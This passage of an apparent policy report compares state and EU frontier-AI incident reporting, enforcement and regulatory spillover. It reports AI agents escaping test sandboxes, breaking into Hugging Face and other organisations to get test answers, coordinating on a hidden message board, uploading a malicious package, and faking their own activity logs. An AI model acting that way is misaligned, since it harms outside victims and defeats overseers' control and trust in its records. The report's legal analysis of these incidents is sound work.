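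California's Office of Emergency Services can pass the report on, and the attorney general can sue if the company files it late. Neither can use the reporting rules to stop further tests. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and ask the company to restrict the model in Europe, but that would not end a test in Virginia.

### What the recipients may share

Once California has the report, its Office of Emergency Services or attorney general may send it to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists these recipients and notes that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. An official in Ohio therefore cannot get a report by filing a records request. Illinois has almost the same list of recipients and a similar exemption.

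Neither list mentions other states. "State agencies" in an Illinois statute most naturally means Illinois agencies. The act does not expressly forbid sending a report to Ohio, but a cautious official would probably treat the lists as complete, especially since the act requires officials to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before sharing anything. Ohio's public records law might also apply to a copy held there. It would be safer to send the report to a federal agency, which might then inform Ohio.

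The rules are tighter for the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers file every few months. Illinois must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know", and its permission to share covers only incident reports. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing because these summaries are among the most likely sources of information that matters for national security. If the San Francisco company had warned in January that its model was good at escaping from test environments, Illinois might have been unable to pass the warning to federal officials.

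State and local governments use the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center to warn one another about ordinary cyber threats, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. California could probably use it to describe the software flaw that the model exploited, without passing on the developer's report.

Reporting an incident to California can be easier than getting information from it. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to California, New York and Illinois, so the Ohio hospital could file its own account in all three states, but it would have no right to see the company's account.

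Article 78(5) of the AI Act is the one exception in Europe's confidentiality rules. It lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the Union, but only after they have agreed on how to protect it. Arnold and Llerena urge the United States to use this provision. It is less clear whether a US state office such as California's would count as a foreign country's regulator, so the federal government would be the easier partner.

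The public will get only totals from incident reports. California's first yearly summary, with names removed, is due by 1 January 2027. New York's summaries begin in 2028, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029.

### A federal report in place of a state one

California can accept a federal report in place of a state one only under a federal rule it has approved in advance. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rule then satisfies the state's reporting duty, even if it sends California nothing. No federal reporting statute for frontier AI exists for the office to designate, so telling the FBI about the escape would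 not excuse the company from telling California.

Davis Polk, a law firm, reports that New York's new office may also approve federal rules as an alternative. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits. A federal law that covered only incident reports could therefore replace California's report but not Illinois's.

Such a substitution would save developers some paperwork, but California would then depend on federal officials to learn of an incident at a company based in San Francisco.

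### The Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 was a test case for California's definition. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible. The models had been taking a hacking test and broke in to get the answers.

Arnold and Llerena applied the legal definition to the incident soon afterwards. Nobody had died or been injured, and the financial damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. The models had arguably deceived OpenAI. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception. The hardest element to show was a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and they concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

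KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This claim is too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests meant to bring out deceptive behaviour.

California's officials also thought the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Later that month, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published new evidence that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board, around 700 had joined the attack, and some had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like deceiving the developer than anything known in July. The state could still argue that the attack did not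 show a greater risk of mass death, but its case is weaker than it was at the hearing.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill probably fitted the attack better, because its reportable events included a model acting on its own and a critical failure of controls. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have argued that the attack was not reportable.

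An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, but KQED's account of the statement names none of them and gives no date. Less is documented about an attack in May, when OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of it from Reuters on 4 September. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover this attack either, and does not mention OpenAI telling any German or EU authority.

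### Break-ins by other companies' models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case for the victim, Claude took passwords and accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour.

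| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Began the review and stopped all hacking tests |
| 24 July | Identified the three incidents |
| 27 July | Notified its testing partner and the three organisations, one of which it could not reach at first |
| 30 July | Published its account |
| August | Found a fourth incident, from January |

Anthropic also told the PyPI team. Neither Anthropic's July account nor the opening summary of the assessment it published in September mentions a government authority. The summary says the company had notified "all affected parties".

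None of the four incidents clearly met the state definition. Anthropic reported no injuries and found that Claude had never tried to hide evidence of its actions. California's reporting duty also covers only models above the law's compute threshold. If the break-ins counted as serious cybersecurity breaches, the EU's code might have required a report within five days, or by 29 July for the first three. The July account does not mention such a report. It is unclear whether the EU duty applies when all the victims are outside the EU.

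The state reporting deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one has occurred. Anthropic did not notice the January incident for about seven months, so even a 24-hour rule would not have produced a report before August. Two of the victims in the first three incidents had not noticed anything either.

Meta and Google have confirmed similar break-ins during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover Meta's. The same definition would apply to Google's. Under it, a break-in that injures nobody counts only if it causes catastrophic damage or involves deceiving the developer.

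In another case, the British government learned of an incident first-hand because its own staff ran the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and reported on 4 August that the model had taken unauthorised actions online.

California's legislators cannot easily tell whether companies follow the reporting rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the law as a first step but says California must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

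A definition wide enough to cover every case of a model cheating or testing the limits of its environment could overwhelm a small office with reports, because developers see such behavior often. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failed safeguards, which would clearly have included the Hugging Face attack. Less urgent events would go into regular summaries.

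### General law when no AI law applies

A state attorney general can act even if no critical safety incident has occurred. Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most also ban unfair ones. The attorney general can usually demand documents before suing, and can then ask a court for penalties and an order to change the practice.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

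The claim about broken promises is familiar, because attorneys general often sue companies whose statements about security turn out to be untrue. The nuisance claim is more ambitious. A public nuisance interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a community, as a polluted river does, and a court can order whoever caused it to fix it. Bonta argues that testing dangerous models without proper safeguards puts the public at risk. If a judge agreed, the court could order OpenAI to change how it develops models, which no official can do under SB 53.

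California's courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies responsible for having promoted lead paint for use in homes decades earlier. OpenAI can reply that its agents attacked one company and that a risk of future attacks is not yet a nuisance. It has also said publicly that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, though a common practice can still be unsafe.

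Ohio would have a harder time in the Virginia example. Its main consumer law covers sales to people for personal or household use, and the injured patient had bought nothing from the San Francisco company. The attorney general could sue if the company had misled Ohio subscribers about how safely it tested its models, but that case would concern the subscribers rather than the hospital. A nuisance claim would also be difficult because the Ohio Supreme Court barred such claims over the sale of a product in a 2024 opioid case, though Ohio could argue that the damage came from a test rather than a sale. The hospital and the patient could also sue.

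General law is also slow. Bonta sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and by then the company had paused its training twice and resumed it.

### The coalition investigating OpenAI

States can share the work through a multistate investigation, which a few attorneys general usually lead and others join under a confidentiality agreement. Each state still relies on its own consumer law. Joining one could be Ohio's best way to see the San Francisco company's logs, since the states in a coalition can share documents that California's Office of Emergency Services might not be free to send.

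The investigation of OpenAI that became public in June 2026 is a large example. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, counts 42 attorneys general and reports that New York's attorney general served a subpoena on 12 June. The subpoena covered documents on advertising, user data, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and company policies. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that adds "model sycophancy" to these topics, meaning a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

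These subjects show how far general consumer law reaches. No state frontier law regulates flattery, but an attorney general could argue that a company acts unfairly if it keeps vulnerable people talking by telling them what they want to hear. The subpoena came more than a month before the Hugging Face attack became public, so it was not a response to models escaping.

By early December, the coalition does not appear to have announced a lawsuit, a settlement or any findings. California's November suit concerns the attack and does not seem to have come from the coalition's work. Six months is not long for such a case. A similar coalition began investigating Instagram's effects on children in November 2021, and 33 states jointly sued Instagram's owner, Meta, almost two years later. AI developers would replace a model several times in that period.

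A large coalition can still put strong pressure on a company. If OpenAI settled with 42 states, it would probably change its product nationwide rather than keep an older version for the other eight. But a settlement binds only the states that sign it, so a state outside the coalition could continue its own case, as Florida could with the suit it filed on 1 June.

### Staff and money

The three states with frontier AI laws fund enforcement differently. New York charges large developers a share of what its Department of Financial Services spends on administering their disclosure filings, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Illinois also divides the cost of running its act among large developers and can recover a shortfall from earlier years. If the Illinois office needed $3 million a year and six developers paid equal shares, each would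 owe $500,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that makes more than $500 million. California's SB 53 has no such fee, so the Office of Emergency Services has to fund its AI work from public money that is also needed for wildfires and earthquakes.

The attorneys general have much larger organisations. California's Department of Justice has more than 5,000 staff and a yearly budget of over $1 billion, and New York's attorney general has about 2,000 staff. Most of these employees do other work, such as criminal cases or defending the state in court, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people could investigate a model. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. Ohio and Virginia also have consumer protection lawyers, but no office that receives reports about frontier models.

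States can use money from developers to pay experts, but they must still find them. California's emergency office has recruited at least one, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report while at the University of Oxford. AI laboratories compete for the same people, and two others who worked on that report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

Even a well-staffed office would struggle to verify a developer's account independently. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. A state would need access to the same records and a great deal of computing power to repeat that search.

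Outside evaluators can do some of this work, but the developer decides what they see. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the problem. Anthropic has promised METR wider access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. An attorney general with a subpoena can demand information about the May activity without the developer's permission, but may need an evaluator's help to understand it.

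## How one jurisdiction's rules change what companies do everywhere

A government's rules can change an AI product even where that government has no power, if the company decides that making one version for everyone is cheaper than making two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect" when the rules come from the EU.

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, described a "California effect" in 1995. Federal law let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than other states. Carmakers did not want to lose Californian buyers, so they built cleaner cars. Other states and eventually Congress adopted similar limits.

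A rule can spread when companies choose to follow it elsewhere or when other governments copy it. New York and Illinois, for example, copied long passages of California's SB 53 into their own frontier AI laws. California Governor Gavin Newsom seems to have wanted this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his signing statement on the state's role in shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". It is harder to show that companies have changed what they do elsewhere because of one jurisdiction's AI rules.

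### Bradford's five conditions

In Bradford's account, a company applies one jurisdiction's rule to all its customers when five conditions hold:

- The market is too large for the company to give up.
- An authority there has the skill and the legal powers to enforce the rule.
- The rule is stricter than the rules elsewhere, so a company that follows it satisfies the others as well.
- The rule depends on where the customers are, and they will not move to suit the company.
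- Separate versions of the product would cost more than a single one.

The EU, with about 450 million people, easily meets the first condition, and California probably does too. Customers such as hospitals also won't move to another jurisdiction to get a different chatbot. Enforcement is less certain. The European Commission has been able to fine model providers only since August, and California officials cannot easily check whether a model exceeds the compute threshold.

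No jurisdiction has the strictest rules on every point. CSIS finds that EU law covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any state law, including damage to infrastructure and violations of people's rights. But Illinois will require a yearly independent audit from 2028, which the AI Act does not require, so a developer that followed EU rules everywhere would still have extra work in Illinois.

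The fifth condition depends on which part of the product a rule affects.

| Part of the product | Cost of separate versions | Likely result of a strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Very high | One model for everyone |
| Safety documents | Low, but one document is cheaper | One public document with local additions |
| Product features | Often low | A local version, or a delay where the rule applies |

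EU copyright law could change how companies train models outside the EU. It lets publishers refuse to have their work used for data mining, and the AI Act requires model providers to have a policy for complying with it. A recital of the Act says this duty applies to any provider that sells a model in the Union, wherever the training took place. If a newspaper in Lyon refused, the San Francisco company would probably leave its articles out of the single training run in Texas, and the hospital in Ohio would get a model trained without them. But recitals are not binding, and developers publish too little about their data for outsiders to see how often this happens.

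Features are easier to vary by country because a company can check which country a user is in. After Italy's order in 2023, for example, OpenAI added an age check only for Italy. Sorting customers by nationality is much harder, so when the June export order barred foreigners from Fable 5, Americans lost access too.

### One public safety document for several laws

Developers have had to decide whether to write one safety framework for California and the EU or two. OpenAI published a single document for both, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. It is the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) presents the document as an explanation of how its practices fit the new legal requirements.

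OpenAI's text combines California's rules with the EU's. It uses California's measure of catastrophe but also covers "harmful manipulation", such as campaigns to sway an election, which is a risk in the EU's code but not in SB 53. It applies to every model that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, so it can cover models too small for California's law. A European rule can therefore give American readers information about OpenAI's models. The section on manipulation is thin, though. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets levels of danger for the other risks but not for this one.

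Some of the work remains separate for each jurisdiction. OpenAI's main American company is responsible for complying with SB 53, while an Irish company is the legal provider in the EU and has its own board to oversee the risks. In the framework, OpenAI also promises to update a model's safety report when the original reasons for accepting its risks no longer hold, but only for models under the AI Act.

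Anthropic similarly says in its announcement that its Frontier Compliance Framework will cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Both companies also keep an older voluntary policy for their own decisions, which may go further than the law or define risks differently. xAI (2025) states in its framework that it complies with California's act.

Companies respond differently to EU rules. PPC Land reports that in 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, citing legal uncertainty, although OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to it. The AI Act still binds Meta if it sells a general-purpose model in Europe, but Meta has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

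These documents are weaker evidence of a Brussels or California effect than they seem, because companies were publishing safety frameworks before either law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and twelve companies had written one by December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. According to CSIS, the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did. Companies therefore had some influence on the legislators too.

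The laws probably did more to keep the frameworks in place than to create them. Anthropic argues that SB 53 stops developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows. That is broadly right in that developers must keep a framework, but they can still weaken it if they publish the new version and their reasons for the change.

### Products that companies held back from Europe

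A company can also respond to a strict rule by withholding its product where the rule applies and leaving it unchanged elsewhere, as some have done in Europe.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard, 2023 | Arrived about four months after the US launch | The Irish data protection regulator wanted more information |
| Meta's Llama models for text and images, 2024 | No licence for people and companies based in the EU | Unpredictable European regulation |
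| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Reached iPhones about five months late | Digital Markets Act |
| Apple's Siri AI, 2026 | Missing from iPhones and iPads | Digital Markets Act |

None of these companies mainly blamed the AI Act, whose duties for model providers began only in August 2025. DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) reported that Apple had already cited the Digital Markets Act (DMA) in June 2024, when it delayed its first set of AI features in Europe. The DMA is a competition law that stops the largest platforms from shutting out rivals.

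The dispute over Siri AI is about what Apple would have to offer its competitors. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) claims that EU regulators would require Apple to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their other apps. Apple proposed a go-between called Trusted System Agent that would let rivals use the same features more safely. It wanted to launch Siri AI immediately and introduce the go-between over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this and every other proposal.

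A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the decision was Apple's alone because "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. Both sides could be right, because the act does not forbid the launch, but launching would oblige Apple to open the same functions to rivals, which it does not want to do on the Commission's terms.

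Some observers doubt Apple's explanation. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman sees the delay as a way to pressure Brussels. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) calls the legal argument a pretext, suggesting that Apple had probably not finished the product and could have launched it without certain extras. Apple has an interest in making the DMA unpopular, but that does not show its security concerns are false. In early November, Siri AI was still unavailable on European iPhones.

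EU users can have Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone, because the Commission has designated Apple's iPhone and iPad software under the DMA but not its Mac software. When a company can vary its products by device and market like this, a European rule need not change anything for American customers. An iPhone user in Ohio gets Siri AI, and Apple does not have to open the iPhone to rival assistants there.

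### What California's licence did to Waymo

California has much stronger powers over driverless cars than over AI models, because a company needs the state's permission to run the cars. On 5 November 2026, three cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November the Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, finding that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

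Waymo was ordered off freeways only in California, but it also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It had offered freeway rides only in those three cities, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County. Its cars kept running on city streets.

Bradford's conditions explain this pause only in part. Waymo could easily have separated its services by state, since a car in Phoenix does not need California's permission to use an Arizona freeway. A fault in shared software is a more likely reason. In May, Waymo had paused freeway rides in several markets to fix how its cars handled construction zones, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Cars with the same fault would be dangerous in every state. Waymo would also have had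 trouble defending itself in court if one of its cars had hit a road worker in Phoenix a week after a regulator had called the cars a hazard.

It would help to know which freeways Waymo returns to first. If it resumed in Phoenix while California's ban was still in force, the ban would look less important than the software. If it waited for the California DMV's approval before resuming anywhere, the DMV would in practice be setting the standard for other states.

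The licence gives California several things that SB 53 does not.

| | Driverless car permit | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The company has to satisfy the state that its cars are safe | The company has to publish documents |
| When a danger appears | The DMV can restrict the service itself | The attorney general can sue over a broken rule |
| Who has to prove something | The company, to get the restriction lifted | The state, to get a penalty |
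| Effect on the product | Service stops or shrinks | None directly |

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the version of the permit rules adopted in April. A maker of ordinary-sized cars has to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer a commercial service. It also has to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the cars are safe. The DMV can then limit the size of the fleet and where, how fast and in what weather the cars drive. Officials are more likely to act on a problem on freeways because they can do so without shutting down the whole service.

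A licence also gives the state a reason to review a product again when it changes. Waymo needs a second approval, from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to carry passengers. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a new passenger safety plan in August, after Waymo had expanded its service area and added a new type of vehicle with the DMV's approval. SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, but nobody has to approve the modification.

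The DMV acted six days after the incident on Route 101. California took months to sue over the Hugging Face attack, and the lawsuit has not yet forced OpenAI to change anything.

Licensing still has limits. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but its cars still drove into construction zones again. Anyone on the road can see a car in the wrong lane, whereas a model's ability to help with a pathogen may stay hidden until somebody tests for it. A state that licensed frontier models would therefore need skilled testers, and it would face constitutional objections if it tried to control releases outside its borders.

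### Moving to escape the rules

The opposite worry is that companies will move to wherever the rules are laxest, and that governments will weaken their rules to attract them. Good evidence for this would be a company that moved regulated work to a place where a rule did not apply, soon after that rule was introduced. Lower taxes, cheaper electricity or better access to staff should not easily explain the move. Comparing the company with similar ones that the rule did not cover would strengthen the evidence.

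In December 2016, the California DMV cancelled the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because the company was testing them in San Francisco without the required state permit. Within days, Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit. But in March 2017, Uber got the California permit and resumed testing in the state. It could move its tests elsewhere, but it had to operate in San Francisco to serve passengers there.

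The best-known threat by an AI company to leave a jurisdiction over its rules came in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. A few days later he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since SB 53 took effect, but this is weak evidence that regulation does not drive companies away, because complying with SB 53 costs them little. A training run in Texas is equally weak evidence that developers are leaving to avoid regulation, since they go there for land and electricity.

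If the San Francisco company moved its head office to Austin to avoid SB 53, its sales to Californians would still expose it to a lawsuit in California. New York's law does not depend on where the company's managers work. METR describes the EU's safety rules as generally binding any company that deploys a large enough model in the EU, so the move would not avoid those rules either.

To escape a rule that applies to any company selling in a jurisdiction, the company would have to give up its customers there. If a tenth of its $2 billion revenue came from California, leaving that market would cost it $200 million a year. Complying with SB 53 mostly means paying people to write and check documents.

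The risk of relocation is greatest for rules on research and internal use, because moving could make more difference when a company never sells the model. SB 53 requires summaries of the risks of using frontier models internally, but a company with its offices, staff and servers in Texas might persuade a court that California cannot regulate what happens there. California's whistleblower rules could also lose much of their effect if the employees worked in Texas.

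### Should one state set policy for the country?

Many opponents of state AI laws worry more about strict states than about lax ones. R Street Institute's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, written before SB 53 became law, argues that California is so large that its rules spread across the country, and that Congress should act instead. It quotes President Trump's warning that otherwise "the most restrictive state will be the one that rules". Kevin Frazier's complaint that people outside a state have no vote on its rules supports the same conclusion.

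R Street also worries about start-ups, citing an estimate that a slight change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees, when a start-up has about $55,000 to spend each month. This is a fair complaint about broad laws on automated decisions, but it hardly applies to SB 53. A company with that budget cannot afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and the heaviest duties in the final act apply only to large developers.

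CSIS sees the states as useful test beds whose experience can inform a federal law. Anthropic supported SB 53 while asking for a federal law with similar duties. Congress can replace the state rules once it agrees on a replacement.

Lax rules also affect people outside the state that sets them. If Texas let a developer run dangerous tests with poor security, a model could escape and attack a hospital in California, whose residents cannot vote in Texas. And if no government set any rules, developers would make these choices about testing and security for everyone.

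R Street's objection is strongest for rules on training, where a company cannot easily offer different versions. If California just required a warning label on a chatbot, the company could show the label only to Californians. Texans would also see it if the company decided that one version for everyone was simpler.
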